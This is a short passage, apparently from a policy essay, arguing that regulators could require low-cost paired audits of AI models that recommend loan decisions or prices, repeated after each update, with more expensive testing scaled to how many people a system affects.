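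The basic test is inexpensive: a paired audit of 1,390 applications needs 2,780 short prompts, which cost a trivial amount next to the price of a single mortgage. Regulators could reasonably require this audit, using the lender's own prompt, for any model that recommends a loan decision or a price, and require it again after every update. The case for flexibility is much stronger for more expensive work, such as testing loan officers or searching for alternatives with smaller gaps. It makes sense for the amount of that work to depend on how many people the system affects and how much it can cost them.
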